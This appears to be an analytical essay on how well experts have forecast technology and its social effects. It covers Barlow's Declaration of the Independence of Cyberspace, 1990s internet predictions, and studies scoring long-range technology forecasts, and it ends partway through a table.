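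Age has become a new ground for exclusion. Australia banned under-16s from ten large social media platforms in December 2025, and by March 2026 the companies had deleted about 5 million accounts. Few people would call this an injustice of the kind Barlow meant, but it tests his view that such rules can't be enforced. One early study found that 85% of the under-16s surveyed were still using social media. Another found that more than 60% of 14- and 15-year-olds were, and most of those said they had tricked the age checks. The ban may yet succeed by making social media less common among children, but in its first months teenagers mostly behaved as Barlow would have predicted.

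The Declaration's prediction that everyone could enter cyberspace regardless of economic power was false, as differences in access by income are enough to show. A prediction that most of humanity would gain access would have been a good one, but Barlow didn't make it.

### Order from shared ethics

The early internet did run on trust to a surprising extent. A computer scientist named Jon Postel had managed the system of internet names and numbers since 1977, under a contract with the US Defense Department. In 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional root servers, the machines at the top of the address system, to treat his own server as the authority. All eight agreed, and Kerr suggests they may have done so out of respect for him. The arrangement ended when a White House official, Ira Magaziner, threatened to sue and Postel gave way.

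The auction site eBay changed in a similar way as it grew. It opened in 1995 and relied on trust and informal settlement of disputes. A small community can punish a cheat by shunning him, but among millions of strangers he can open another account. By 2006 eBay had 800 security staff, who worked closely with the police, and it chose which countries to enter partly by the quality of their courts. It stayed out of Russia because contracts there were unreliable.

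In an interview with Greg Ross of American Scientist Online, Goldsmith gave two reasons why the internet never became a self-governing country. It had no cohesive body of citizens, and attempts to have a "global Internet community" elect board members of ICANN, the internet address body, were embarrassing. It also had no physical force, so users needed existing states to protect property and prevent fraud. But he said that the internet governs itself in many respects, as clubs and professions do, and that its technical protocols amount to a minimal global government.

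Private companies now do much of the governing, which Barlow did not foresee. The Declaration attacks the "information industries" but doesn't mention companies setting the rules for everyone else. The law he was protesting, the Communications Decency Act, helped them do so. Its Section 230, which survived the 1997 ruling, largely shielded websites from liability for what their users posted and left them free to moderate it as they liked. ECAEF's *Cyberspace at thirty* (2026), an essay from a free-market institute, credits Section 230 with protecting forums, blogs and Wikipedia, and also with the rise of Facebook and YouTube. It calls the result "a corporate protectorate".

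Governments have since begun to regulate these private rule-makers. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post and a way to appeal. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In February 2026, by contrast, India cut the deadline for removing material flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. That leaves little time to check whether a complaint is justified, so a cautious company will delete the material before checking. In both cases the company still acts on the post, but governments decide how much discretion it has.

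Barlow's prediction that cyberspace would govern itself is mostly false. It holds for technical standards and for communities such as Wikipedia, where volunteers write and enforce most of the rules, but not where strangers trade, quarrel or defraud each other, which is where order is hardest to keep.

### Free copying

Copying was almost free in 1996 and costs even less now. Barlow drew the wrong conclusion about copyright from this, though events seemed to support him for several years. Millions of people took up file-sharing services in the late 1990s. The American record industry sued Napster, which kept a central directory of songs, and won. It then sued Grokster, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not build its business on encouraging infringement. The industry also sued thousands of individual users.

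Kerr disagreed with Goldsmith and Wu, whose book he was reviewing, about what these lawsuits achieved. Goldsmith and Wu thought the lawsuits had substantially reduced file sharing and cleared the way for iTunes, Apple's licensed music store, which by then was as successful as the sharing networks. Kerr counted file sharing as a failure of enforcement because its use remained very high. Both views can be right, because copyright can serve its purpose without stopping most copying. As Kerr put it, copyright owners "merely need to sell enough products" to have a reason to keep creating.

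Licensed streaming has settled much of that dispute in the owners' favour. Khoo says it became mainstream in 2012–2016, when Netflix and Spotify took off. Spotify reported 263 million paying subscribers at the end of 2024. Nearly all of them could have found the same songs for free, but they paid for a catalogue that works on every device, without searching for files or risking a virus. It is hard to say how much of this came from lawsuits that made the free alternatives less convenient, and how much from a good legal service that made paying easier.

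Barlow was half right about copyright. As he predicted, copyright owners never managed to stop people from copying their work. But they kept their property by selling access to it, and the industries he called "increasingly obsolete" still make money from it.

### Barlow's own verdict

Barlow assessed the Declaration himself in a 2016 essay for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, twenty years after writing it. He admitted that he had been naïve about the Russian government and the Russian mob. He explained that unwritten social contracts worked well in Wyoming, where he came from, and said that self-regulation online had developed "to some degree" but in most ways had not. But he did not believe that the nation state had brought the internet under control, and he finished by saying that the text "holds up" and telling readers to judge it for themselves.

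In 2016, Barlow wrote that anyone who was "reasonably savvy technically" could still say anything without fear of reprisal. This was a fair description of many skilled users at the time, but the Declaration had promised that freedom to "anyone, anywhere", and skilled users are a small minority. Recent crackdowns in Russia and Iran have made the claim doubtful even for them.

He said that the Chinese government did not want to cut its smartest people off from those in the West, and wanted only to prevent another Cultural Revolution. That may well be an accurate account of Chinese policy, but it describes a state deciding who gets access to what, which the Declaration had said was impossible.

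He argued against the fear of surveillance by pointing out that the NSA was now calling for wider use of encryption, and that the State Department was among the most effective distributors of anonymity tools to dissidents in the Middle East. His evidence for the internet's independence was that one government was helping people defy others, and such help can stop when that government changes its policy. Hendrix and Jahangir report that the Trump administration slashed American spending on democracy and internet-freedom projects in 2025, which severely affected Freedom House and other organizations.

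Barlow's last argument was that the struggle between control and openness remained in "the same dead heat" as in 1996. By then Freedom House had recorded five yearly declines in a row, and it has recorded eleven more since. Its index depends on judgment and began too late to cover the first decade after the Declaration, when openness may well have been gaining. But if the two sides were evenly matched, some years should have shown improvement, and none has since the declines began.

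In an interview with The Economist the same month, Barlow conceded that governments were as good as ever at imposing their will on "people whose bodies they can lay a hand on". Afflictor's *I Will Stand By Much Of The Document As Written* (2016), a blog post, reprints part of the interview. Barlow still thought that technology made people harder to find, and that governments couldn't silence them even after cornering them. His examples were Edward Snowden, Julian Assange and Chelsea Manning. Manning was then serving a 35-year sentence, and Snowden could give paid talks because he was living in Russia, out of reach of American police. Snowden's freedom to speak depended on the country he was in, as Goldsmith and Wu had argued was true of everyone.

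### Thirty years on

The Declaration's thirtieth anniversary in February 2026 brought new verdicts, most of them harsh. ECAEF calls it "both a triumph of spirit and a failure in practice". Digital Watch titled its piece *Why cyberspace doesn't exist* (2026). In Internet Society's *What does digital sovereignty means for … policy makers, educators, the government* (2026), Europeans ask whether they can have sovereignty over their own part of the internet, where the Declaration had tried to abolish it. Evelyn's *You weary giants of flesh and steel* (2026), a blog post for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, treats independence online as a fight still in progress, which is close to Barlow's own view in 2016.

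CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* argues that the Declaration and the legal shield for platforms together created a lasting assumption that technology should move faster than law and politics. If so, the forecast did harm by delaying some of the regulation that eventually proved it wrong. The legal shield probably mattered more than the manifesto because it changed what companies could be sued for, and American politicians of the time had their own reasons for leaving a growing industry alone.

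| Prediction | Outcome | Verdict | The step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States' border controls will soon fail | China has filtered for over twenty years; a record 313 shutdowns worldwide in 2025 | False, though digital media did spread as he expected | That a network without borders has no physical points to control. Its cables, companies and users are all in some country |
| Existing legal ideas will have no hold online | Courts apply libel, contract, copyright and free-speech law; policing of hackers and spammers is weak | False | That law needs physical objects to act on. It acts on people and their money |
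| Anyone, anywhere will speak without fear | Billions can publish; 9.1% of users live in countries rated free | False as worded; true of the ability to publish | That a state unable to stop a message can't punish its author |
| Everyone will enter on equal terms | 94% are online in rich countries and 23% in poor ones; harassment over race is common | False, despite huge gains in access | That people would leave their wealth and race behind when they went online |
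| Order will grow out of shared ethics | Companies set most rules, and states increasingly supervise them | Mostly false; true of technical standards and some communities | That the customs of a small, like-minded group would survive the arrival of everyone else |
| Free copying will defeat the ownership of ideas | Copying continues; owners sell subscriptions | Half right | That copyright is worthless unless it stops most copying |

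## Did others forecast the internet's effects better?

Barlow's errors would be weaker evidence that experts forecast technology's social effects poorly if most other forecasters of the 1990s had done well. Four famous optimists and two famous sceptics made claims that we can compare with his. People remember all six partly because of these forecasts, so their results don't give a general failure rate, but they do show which kinds of claim tended to go wrong.

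### Four optimists

Nicholas Negroponte co-founded the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to an account published by the Cato Institute, he and Barlow sat on a panel at Davos in 1996 about whether the nation-state was obsolete. Negroponte had written in a 1995 Wired column that "the nation-state may go away", a prediction now in Elon University's database of early internet predictions. Because he wrote "may", the forecast can't be refuted, but no state has gone away because of the internet. In his book *Being Digital* he also predicted that governments in fifty years would be "both larger and smaller", a forecast that almost any outcome would satisfy.

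Negroponte's most testable forecast, as reported by Elon University, was that in 2000 more people would entertain themselves on the internet than with the television networks. The news site Quartz reports that about 361 million people worldwide used the internet in 2000, and that streaming overtook traditional television in the United States only in the 2020s. He was right about the direction but some twenty years early.

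Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, did best on devices. In *The Road Ahead* (1995) he described a "wallet PC", a pocket computer that would send messages, store photographs, show its owner's position on a map and pay in shops. This capability forecast came true with the smartphone, though Gates expected phones to keep looking much the same. He also foresaw video on demand, but thought cable and telephone companies would lead it. In the foreword, quoted in GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30*, he guessed that readers would later find his correct predictions obvious and his mistakes funny. The wallet PC does look obvious now, but in 1995 portable computers were heavy and few people had a mobile phone.

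Gates was less successful at forecasting the internet's effects. According to Elon University, he thought the world might be about to see "Adam Smith's ideal market, at last", because buyers and sellers would find each other so easily. Shoppers can now compare prices in seconds, but an ideal market has many competing sellers, and a few very large companies came to dominate online search, advertising and retail. Gates also wrote that the internet would change the structure of cities. In a later retrospective, covered in Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on "The Road Ahead"*, he admitted that this had not happened, although he thought the COVID-19 pandemic might cause some of it by reducing commuting.

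Frances Cairncross, a journalist at The Economist, made more forecasts about the internet's effects than Gates did and got more of them right. The title of her 1997 book, *The Death of Distance*, refers first to the cost of communication. She argued that once a company has built a network, sending one more message across the world costs almost nothing. This forecast about the technology's capability came true. Laser Focus World's *The death of distance* (2001) lists ten of the developments in her second edition. She expected poorer countries to run help desks and enter data for richer ones, pay gaps to widen as firms competed for skilled workers, and people to need filters to cope with too much information. All three happened, at least in broad terms. Grossman (2019), in *A short history of the future*, also credits her with foreseeing that industries built on networks would become concentrated,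 where Gates had expected something close to perfect competition.

Readers took her title to make a larger claim, that location would matter much less, and the evidence is mostly against it. Economists measure the effect of distance by estimating how much less two countries trade when they are further apart. Disdier and Head (2008), in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade*, collected 1,467 such estimates from 103 papers and found that the effect grew around the middle of the twentieth century and stayed high afterwards.

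The effect of distance on trade can fall a lot, as it did in the nineteenth century. Jacks (2009), in *Revisiting the death of distance*, used differences in wheat prices between cities to measure trade costs, and estimated that the effect of distance on them was 83% smaller in 1900–1910 than in 1800–1810. Most of that fall came after 1870, with steamships and the telegraph. Economists still disagree about the recent period, and some find a decline when they compare trade between countries with trade inside them. All these studies concern goods, which the internet can't carry, so they test the popular reading of Cairncross's book more than her argument about communication.

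Cairncross told Grossman that her own forecast had missed the importance of physical closeness and the complexity of local supply chains. When Grossman wrote, three of the world's six largest companies by market value were technology firms within 15 miles of each other in Silicon Valley. These companies sold tools for working remotely, but they chose to be near the same engineers, investors and suppliers.

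The boldest of the optimistic forecasts was "The Long Boom", published in Wired in July 1997. Peter Schwartz, a professional futurist, and Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine, promised 25 years of "prosperity, freedom, and a better environment for the whole world". Dunn (2022) checked their forecasts in *The end of the Long Boom* when the 25 years were up. The capability forecasts were good and sometimes too cautious. Schwartz and Leyden predicted that Intel would build a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, and Intel did it in 2005. The effect forecasts included a China that became more democratic as it grew richer, a Britain that joined the euro and electric cars that ended the age of oil in 2008. None of these happened, and the price of oil reached a record in 2008. The vision in the book that followed the article was based on economic growth of 4% to 6% a year, according to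 Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping out the next 20 year boom*. The American economy grew by about 2% a year over the following two decades.

The article also listed ten "scenario spoilers" that might cut the boom short, including a new cold war between the United States and China, a Russian kleptocracy, a plague and a social backlash against change. People rediscover this list every year or so and share it as a prophecy. Leyden later wrote that all ten had appeared in some form without stopping "the overarching story". Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, quotes this with exasperation and calls a scenario of this kind a prediction with "built-in plausible deniability". The complaint is fair, because Schwartz and Leyden gave no probabilities and so could claim to have been right whether or not the boom came.

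### Two sceptics

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had spent two decades online and had written a bestseller about catching a hacker. In his February 1995 article "The Internet? Bah!", reprinted in The Next Web's *Newsweek in 1995* (2010), he said "Baloney" to the idea that business would move from offices and malls to networks, and he mocked the prospect of buying books, newspapers and airline tickets online. He argued that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet handled in a month, that nobody had a trustworthy way to send money over the internet, and that it had no salespeople. These adoption forecasts failed almost at once. Amazon opened that year, and Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of it, according to The 1995 Blog (2017).

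Stoll also predicted that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and no computer network would change the way government works. Quartz marks all three forecasts wrong, which seems too harsh. Stoll was largely wrong about newspapers, whose circulation has fallen by more than half since 2000 in most developed countries, and politics and public administration have changed a good deal too. But schools still depend on teachers. He also complained that when everyone online could speak, few would listen, and that users met harassment, anonymous threats and "a wasteland of unfiltered data". These complaints describe the later internet better than anything in Negroponte's chapter on optimism. Stoll's mistake was to assume that such faults would keep people away. In 2010 he acknowledged that the article had been wrong.

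The economist Paul Krugman, later a Nobel laureate, made narrower and more checkable claims. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), he complained that technology forecasters had been too optimistic, then offered forecasts of his own. The best known was that by "2005 or so" it would be clear that the internet's impact on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He based this forecast of the internet's effects on a forecast of its adoption, that its growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". The number of users instead grew more than fivefold between 2000 and 2010, to almost two billion.

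Krugman put dates and numbers on some of his other predictions. He predicted that productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998 and that inflation would probably exceed 3% in 1999. Productivity growth held up, and consumer prices rose by a little over 2%. Econlib (2010), an economics website, concluded that most of the list had failed, though Krugman was right that raw materials would become much more expensive. According to Econlib (2014), he has since admitted that he was wrong to doubt the productivity boom. He looks worse than Negroponte partly because his claims were easier to prove wrong than those of most forecasters in this group.

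Across the six cases, the optimists were mostly right about what the technology would be able to do, but they often expected adoption too early. Their forecasts of its effects were unreliable whenever they expected it to improve politics. The sceptics were badly wrong about adoption because they assumed the faults of the mid-1990s internet were permanent. Stoll was still better than the optimists at describing how unpleasant life online could become.

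### Collections of predictions

The Elon University database offers a less selective sample, with more than 4,000 predictions made by about a thousand people from 1990 to 1995. Janna Quitney Anderson, a professor at Elon, built it with a research class in 2003, in partnership with the Pew Internet Project. The class copied the method that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had used to collect old forecasts about the telephone. The students spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s, then eight months searching books and periodicals and using search engines to find predictions by them and others. Elon University warns that people who wrote predictive books, especially Gates and Negroponte, are slightly over-represented.

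The compilers also chose their 200 names in 2003, when they already knew who had become important, so the list probably left out most people who had predicted that a rival to the internet would win. The class didn't mark predictions as right or wrong, because it thought most of them were too recent to judge. Nobody appears to have published a hit rate for the whole collection since then, so we can't yet use the best archive of internet forecasts to judge how accurate they were.

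A follow-up survey comes closer to a test because it asked many people the same questions in advance. In September 2004, the Pew Internet Project emailed a list of technology experts and social analysts and asked them to pass the invitation on. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) reports 1,286 replies. About half of the respondents had been online before 1993, and roughly a third worked at universities. Anyone who received the invitation could answer, so the respondents were not a random sample and not all of them were experts. Pew Research Center's *Technology experts and scholars foresee a bigger role for the internet* reports how many agreed with predictions for the next ten years. The outcomes in the last column are approximate judgments because several predictions had no clear threshold.

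| Prediction for 2014 | Agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least one devastating attack on the information network or the country's power grid | 66% | Did not happen in the United States |
| More surveillance by governments and businesses | 59% | Happened |
| Virtual classes become more common, with some grouping by interest or skill instead of age | 57% | Online classes spread; schools still group pupils by age |
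| Telecommuting and home-schooling blur the line between work and leisure | 56% | Blurring happened, mainly through phones and email |
| Anonymous, free music sharing is still easy | 50% | Happened |
| People use the internet to support their political biases and filter out opposing views | 32% | Partly happened; researchers dispute how much |
| Online voting is secure and widespread | 32% | Did not happen, except in a few places such as Estonia |

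As a group, the respondents did reasonably well, but the prediction with the most support was the clearest failure. Half of them also rejected or disputed the claim about political filtering, which became one of the main worries about the internet. The survey measured how many people agreed with each prediction, not how likely they thought it was. If the 66% who expected an attack each thought it slightly more likely than not, they were much less wrong than if they were all certain, but the result would be 66% either way.

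Pew also asked the respondents what had surprised them since the mid-1990s. They were pleasantly surprised by technical developments such as the Web itself, better search and blogs. The unpleasant surprises were social: poorer and rural people still lacked access, political institutions had yet to benefit, and schools had barely changed, although people had expected them to change quickly.

Elon and Pew repeated the exercise in four surveys between 2005 and 2011, asking about life in 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) revisited eight of the predictions. In 2009–10, 81% of respondents agreed that the internet would enhance human intelligence by 2020, but there is no accepted measure of this. In 2005–06, 72% expected the internet to make governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive by 2020. Stephen Downes, one of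 the researchers consulted in 2020, was surprised by how slowly this had gone and thought it would take another ten years to become clear. In 2011, 51% expected technology companies to protect users from government interference, but by 2020 many were helping repressive governments watch people and block information.

The respondents were more accurate when they expected little improvement. In 2007–08, 56% doubted that the internet would make people significantly more tolerant by 2020. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had studied online groups for her doctorate, predicted at the time that it would strengthen the extremes. She later told Vogels and colleagues that the outcome was worse than she had foreseen, because she had expected the hostility to stay online. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had been more hopeful, said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He thought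 most forecasters had treated the internet as a source of information, when it was mainly a place where people interacted.

Vogels and colleagues judged the forecasts in words and didn't calculate a hit rate. They also chose the eight topics themselves, in hindsight. The surveys can therefore illustrate the kinds of mistake a large, informed group made, but they don't reliably measure its accuracy.

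### Effects on democracy and productivity

Even a well-worded forecast about the internet and democracy would have been hard to score before researchers had decades of data. In *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, published online in 2022, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues examined 496 articles. Digital media use tended to go with more political participation and news consumption, often in autocracies and new democracies. It also tended to go with lower trust in political institutions, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies. Most of the studies were correlational, so some of these links may exist because angry people spend more time online.

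In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya had a better way to separate cause from effect, because fast mobile internet reached different regions in different years. They combined maps of its spread with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared changes in opinion where coverage grew with changes where it did not. On average, approval of the government fell as mobile internet arrived. It fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored newspapers and television. In Europe, governing parties lost votes, and among opposition parties only the populist ones gained.

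Both camps of the 1990s were partly right. Negroponte expected the internet to empower people, and it did help citizens learn about corruption that their governments were hiding. It also fed a distrust that he had not expected, in democracies as well as dictatorships. Stoll's claim that no computer network would change the way government works looks wrong, because the internet has changed politics by reducing the vote for governing parties. The Long Boom was hopeful about China, but China censors the internet and so does not meet the condition that Guriev and his co-authors identified.

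The evidence on the economy is also mixed. Output per hour in American businesses grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, about 3% a year from then until 2004, and about 1.5% a year again until 2019. Krugman therefore made his forecast near the start of the boom that he doubted. Two Federal Reserve economists, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, estimated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration between the first and second halves of the decade. But their estimate covers all computers, software and communications equipment, so it doesn't measure the internet's share.

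The boom ended after 2004, though the number of internet users kept rising. If output per hour had kept growing at 3% until 2019, it would have been about a quarter higher than it was. Some economists think productivity statistics miss much of the value of free services such as search and maps, and earlier technologies also took a long time to raise output. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends part of his claim about the economy, but not his remark that people had nothing to say to each other. His forecast for 2005 was still wrong, because the United States had by then had almost a decade of unusually fast growth. Schwartz and Leyden were also wrong to expect permanently faster growth.

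### Who foresaw state control?

Barlow's claim that governments could not rule the internet had serious academic support. David Johnson and David Post, two American lawyers, argued in *Law and Borders* (1996) that law depends on geography. A government has power over a place, an act mostly affects people nearby, residents can consent to the rules, and travellers know that the rules change when they cross a border. Johnson and Post argued that none of this was true online, so cyberspace should count as a separate place with rules made by its users and service providers.

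Jack Goldsmith answered them in 1998 in *Against Cyberanarchy*, arguing that courts already had methods for deciding whose law applied to dealings across borders. He accepted that a state usually could not punish a foreign publisher with no property or staff on its territory, but said it could regulate the users and intermediaries inside its borders. He and Wu later expanded this argument into their book.

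Others reached similar conclusions through different arguments. In a 1997 essay, *Foucault in Cyberspace*, James Boyle criticized internet enthusiasts for picturing the state only as a ruler who issues commands and punishes disobedience. He expected governments to work through private companies and through technology, such as filters and copy protection that enforce a rule automatically. Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) argued that the early internet was hard to govern because its designers had not built in a way to identify users, but that one could be added. Online businesses would want to know who their customers were, and the systems they built to find out would make everyone easier to regulate. Advertisers' interest in locating Yahoo's French visitors is a small example.

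Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, had attacked this outlook in 1995. Silverman (2015), in *Meet the man whose utopian vision for the Internet conquered*, quotes their description of the "Californian Ideology" as a mixture of hippie "free-wheeling spirit" and yuppie "entrepreneurial zeal". Because the American government had paid for the early internet, they doubted that free markets alone had produced it or would keep it open and equal. They said less than Goldsmith about how a state could enforce its laws, but more about private wealth and unequal access. Barlow partly came to agree with them, telling Silverman that anyone whose libertarianism had survived the 1990s and 2000s intact "wasn't paying attention".

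None of these writers gave dates or probabilities, and we now pick them out because events matched their forecasts, so luck could explain some of their success. They were also mostly lawyers and critics of the free market, who were likely to expect law and power to matter whatever the technology. But Johnson and Post were lawyers too, and they drew the opposite conclusion, so legal training can't explain the disagreement.

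Goldsmith's reasoning also implies where state control should be weak, which is better evidence that his method was sound. If states govern by putting pressure on people and companies within reach, they should struggle against spammers and hackers abroad who need no local partner and have no local assets. Kerr later raised these cases against Goldsmith and Wu's book. A forecaster who assumed that governments always win would have missed them. Barlow, by contrast, reasoned mainly from the way messages travel.

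Lessig reasoned well about mechanisms but still made mistaken forecasts. He expected digital certificates, a kind of electronic identity card, to become a common way of identifying people online. Instead, companies identify most users through accounts, phones and advertising trackers. He also feared that copy protection would give copyright owners more control than the law had ever allowed, but copying remained easy. He correctly identified companies' motives for tracking their customers, but he could not predict which product they would use or how much inconvenience customers would accept.

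## How accurate have experts been about other technologies?

Several researchers have collected old forecasts in bulk and checked each one, which brings us closer to a general failure rate than looking at famous forecasters such as Gates and Krugman. Only one of them, George Wise, set out to compare forecasts of technology with forecasts of its effects. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), he compared Americans' predictions about new technologies and their consequences with what had happened since.

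Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions of the technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, though the gap need not be wide.

Wise also found that people with technical training did at most slightly better than others, and that specialists in the technology concerned did no better than anyone else. People who predicted that things would stay the same did about as well as people who predicted change.

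Wise's forecasters were all American, and they had seen electric light, cars and radio arrive but never a computer. He was also judging from 1976, so some forecasts he counted as failures may have come true since. A 1930 prediction that people would see each other's faces while they telephoned would have looked wrong in 1976 but doesn't now. But allowing more time would probably improve the record of technology forecasts at least as much as the record of forecasts about effects, so it's unlikely to close the gap between them.

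### What people expected of the telephone

Scholars have studied early forecasts of the telephone's effects more closely than forecasts about any other technology. To mark the telephone's centenary in 1976, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held seminars on the invention's social impact. Ithiel de Sola Pool, whose method the Elon students later copied, used the occasion to ask what people between 1876 and the Second World War had expected the telephone to do to society.

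Elon University lists the main predictions about the telephone recorded in Pool's 1983 book. Forecasters expected it to strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, let people leave the cities and work more flexibly, take business from the post office, and help doctors, police and fire brigades. They also expected it to foster world peace by bringing nations into closer contact.

The prediction about doctors and fire brigades was the most accurate, and the one about peace was the least. American mail volume kept growing, with interruptions, until the 2000s. The forecast about cities is still hard to judge, because the telephone made it easier both to live in a suburb and to run a company from a skyscraper.

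Some people thought the telephone would defeat crime, and others thought it would help criminals. The hopeful forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or the police. They presumably reasoned that victims could call for help at once, which is true, but thieves could also telephone each other. Historians and social scientists, who might have been expected to do better, published very few significant forecasts about the telephone's social effects.

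Alexander Graham Bell did better on a narrower question, how the telephone would develop and be adopted. In 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, describing a network in which wires would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. He expected other wires to link the cities. His forecast came true. Bell was writing to people with money at stake, so he had to think about what customers would want to do with the telephone.

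Bell and his contemporaries often imagined the telephone as a broadcasting device. At the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, Bell impressed the judges with a recital of Hamlet's soliloquy, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026). In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a "telephone-newspaper" in Hungary, which carried news, stock prices, concerts and lectures to more than 6,000 subscribers. The novelist Edward Bellamy pictured people in slippers choosing among the entertainments of every city on earth. Radio ended the telephone broadcasting business. Forecasters had, unusually, foreseen the social habit better than the technology: they were right that people would want news and music sent into their homes, but wrong about which machine would supply them.

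The most famous error about the telephone was to underestimate its adoption, and it came from people who knew as much about electrical communication as anyone alive. In 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. His company had 185,000 miles of telegraph wire and carried nearly 20 million messages that year, so he had good reason to think that people already had what they needed. A year earlier, Bell's rival Elisha Gray had written that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present".

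American Heritage quotes Pool's advice not to be too harsh on such forecasters, because "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". He meant that scholars a century later still struggled to say what the telephone had done to society. Anyone scoring a forecast of social effects must first work out what those effects were, which is harder than checking whether Bell's network was built.

Elon University also points out that people's hopes and fears for the telephone nearly match their later ones for the internet. If people predict much the same effects, including world peace, for any new means of communication, the predictions probably reflect their general hopes and fears more than the device itself.

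### Lists of inventions

Most later researchers studied forecasts of what technology would be able to do. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one, from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" down to "What were they thinking?". An item counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

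The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The most accurate were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, television broadcast directly from satellites to homes, and many uses of lasers. The least accurate were human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. The judges agreed most about clearly worded forecasts and least about vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

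When Albright divided the list into nine fields, he found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. In each of the other fields, which included transport, health, defence and "lifestyle", half or fewer were correct. He attributed the difference to the fact that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends, but there was no similar trend for hibernation.

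Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, focused more on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. He takes this to mean that they expected at least 90% of the list to happen, partly because they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations probabilities as high as 83% and so must have rated the main list as more likely than that. If they gave every item 90% and 45% of the items came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 baseline. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker, since they say elsewhere in the book that they are not trying to predict, but he thinks they were overconfident on any reading.

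Later forecasters repeated Kahn and Wiener's success with computers. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found the same pattern in forecasts made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army each scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Where the scores conflicted, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the field best.

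The average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communications, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and statements about guns, armour, vehicles and other physical equipment averaged 0.65. The list included contradictory forecasts. One author expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and another expected no aircraft or ground vehicle to have laser weapons at all.

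This is the best result in any of these studies, and some of it comes from the method. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to check and turned guarded forecasts ("it is possible, if sufficient progress is made") into flat ones. They did not count new technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of interpreting old wording. They also worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which funds this kind of long-range research, and concluded that such forecasts were good enough to guide it. On the other hand, their judges scored the forecasts about two years before 2020, so a few late successes may have gone uncounted.

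### Why the hit rates differ so much

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) reported much lower figures. The project checked 310 forecasts, and an extension for the US Defense Department brought the number to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Kott and Perconti report that, in Fye's results, about 38–39% of forecasts looking ten years ahead or less succeeded, compared with only 14% of those looking further.

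The gap between 14% and 76% comes mostly from different definitions of success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted that armies would have robot scouts by 2020. The horizon is 24 years, so the scouts would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027. If they appeared in 2006, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure. Kott and Perconti would count it as fully accurate, because they asked only whether the technology was ready by 2020.

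A planner who has to schedule spending needs a forecast that gets the date right, while someone deciding which research to support can use one that gets only the event right. Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues examined, only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a significant difference. Forecasts based on asking experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while those that extended numerical trends were better at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, contrary to the common belief that technologists always promise things too soon. Andrew Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives mobile phones and computers as examples of technologies that exceeded what even some of their makers expected.

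*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), from the same firm, extended the test beyond technology. It applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, from reports by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome.

| Subject of forecast | Number checked | Share successful |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
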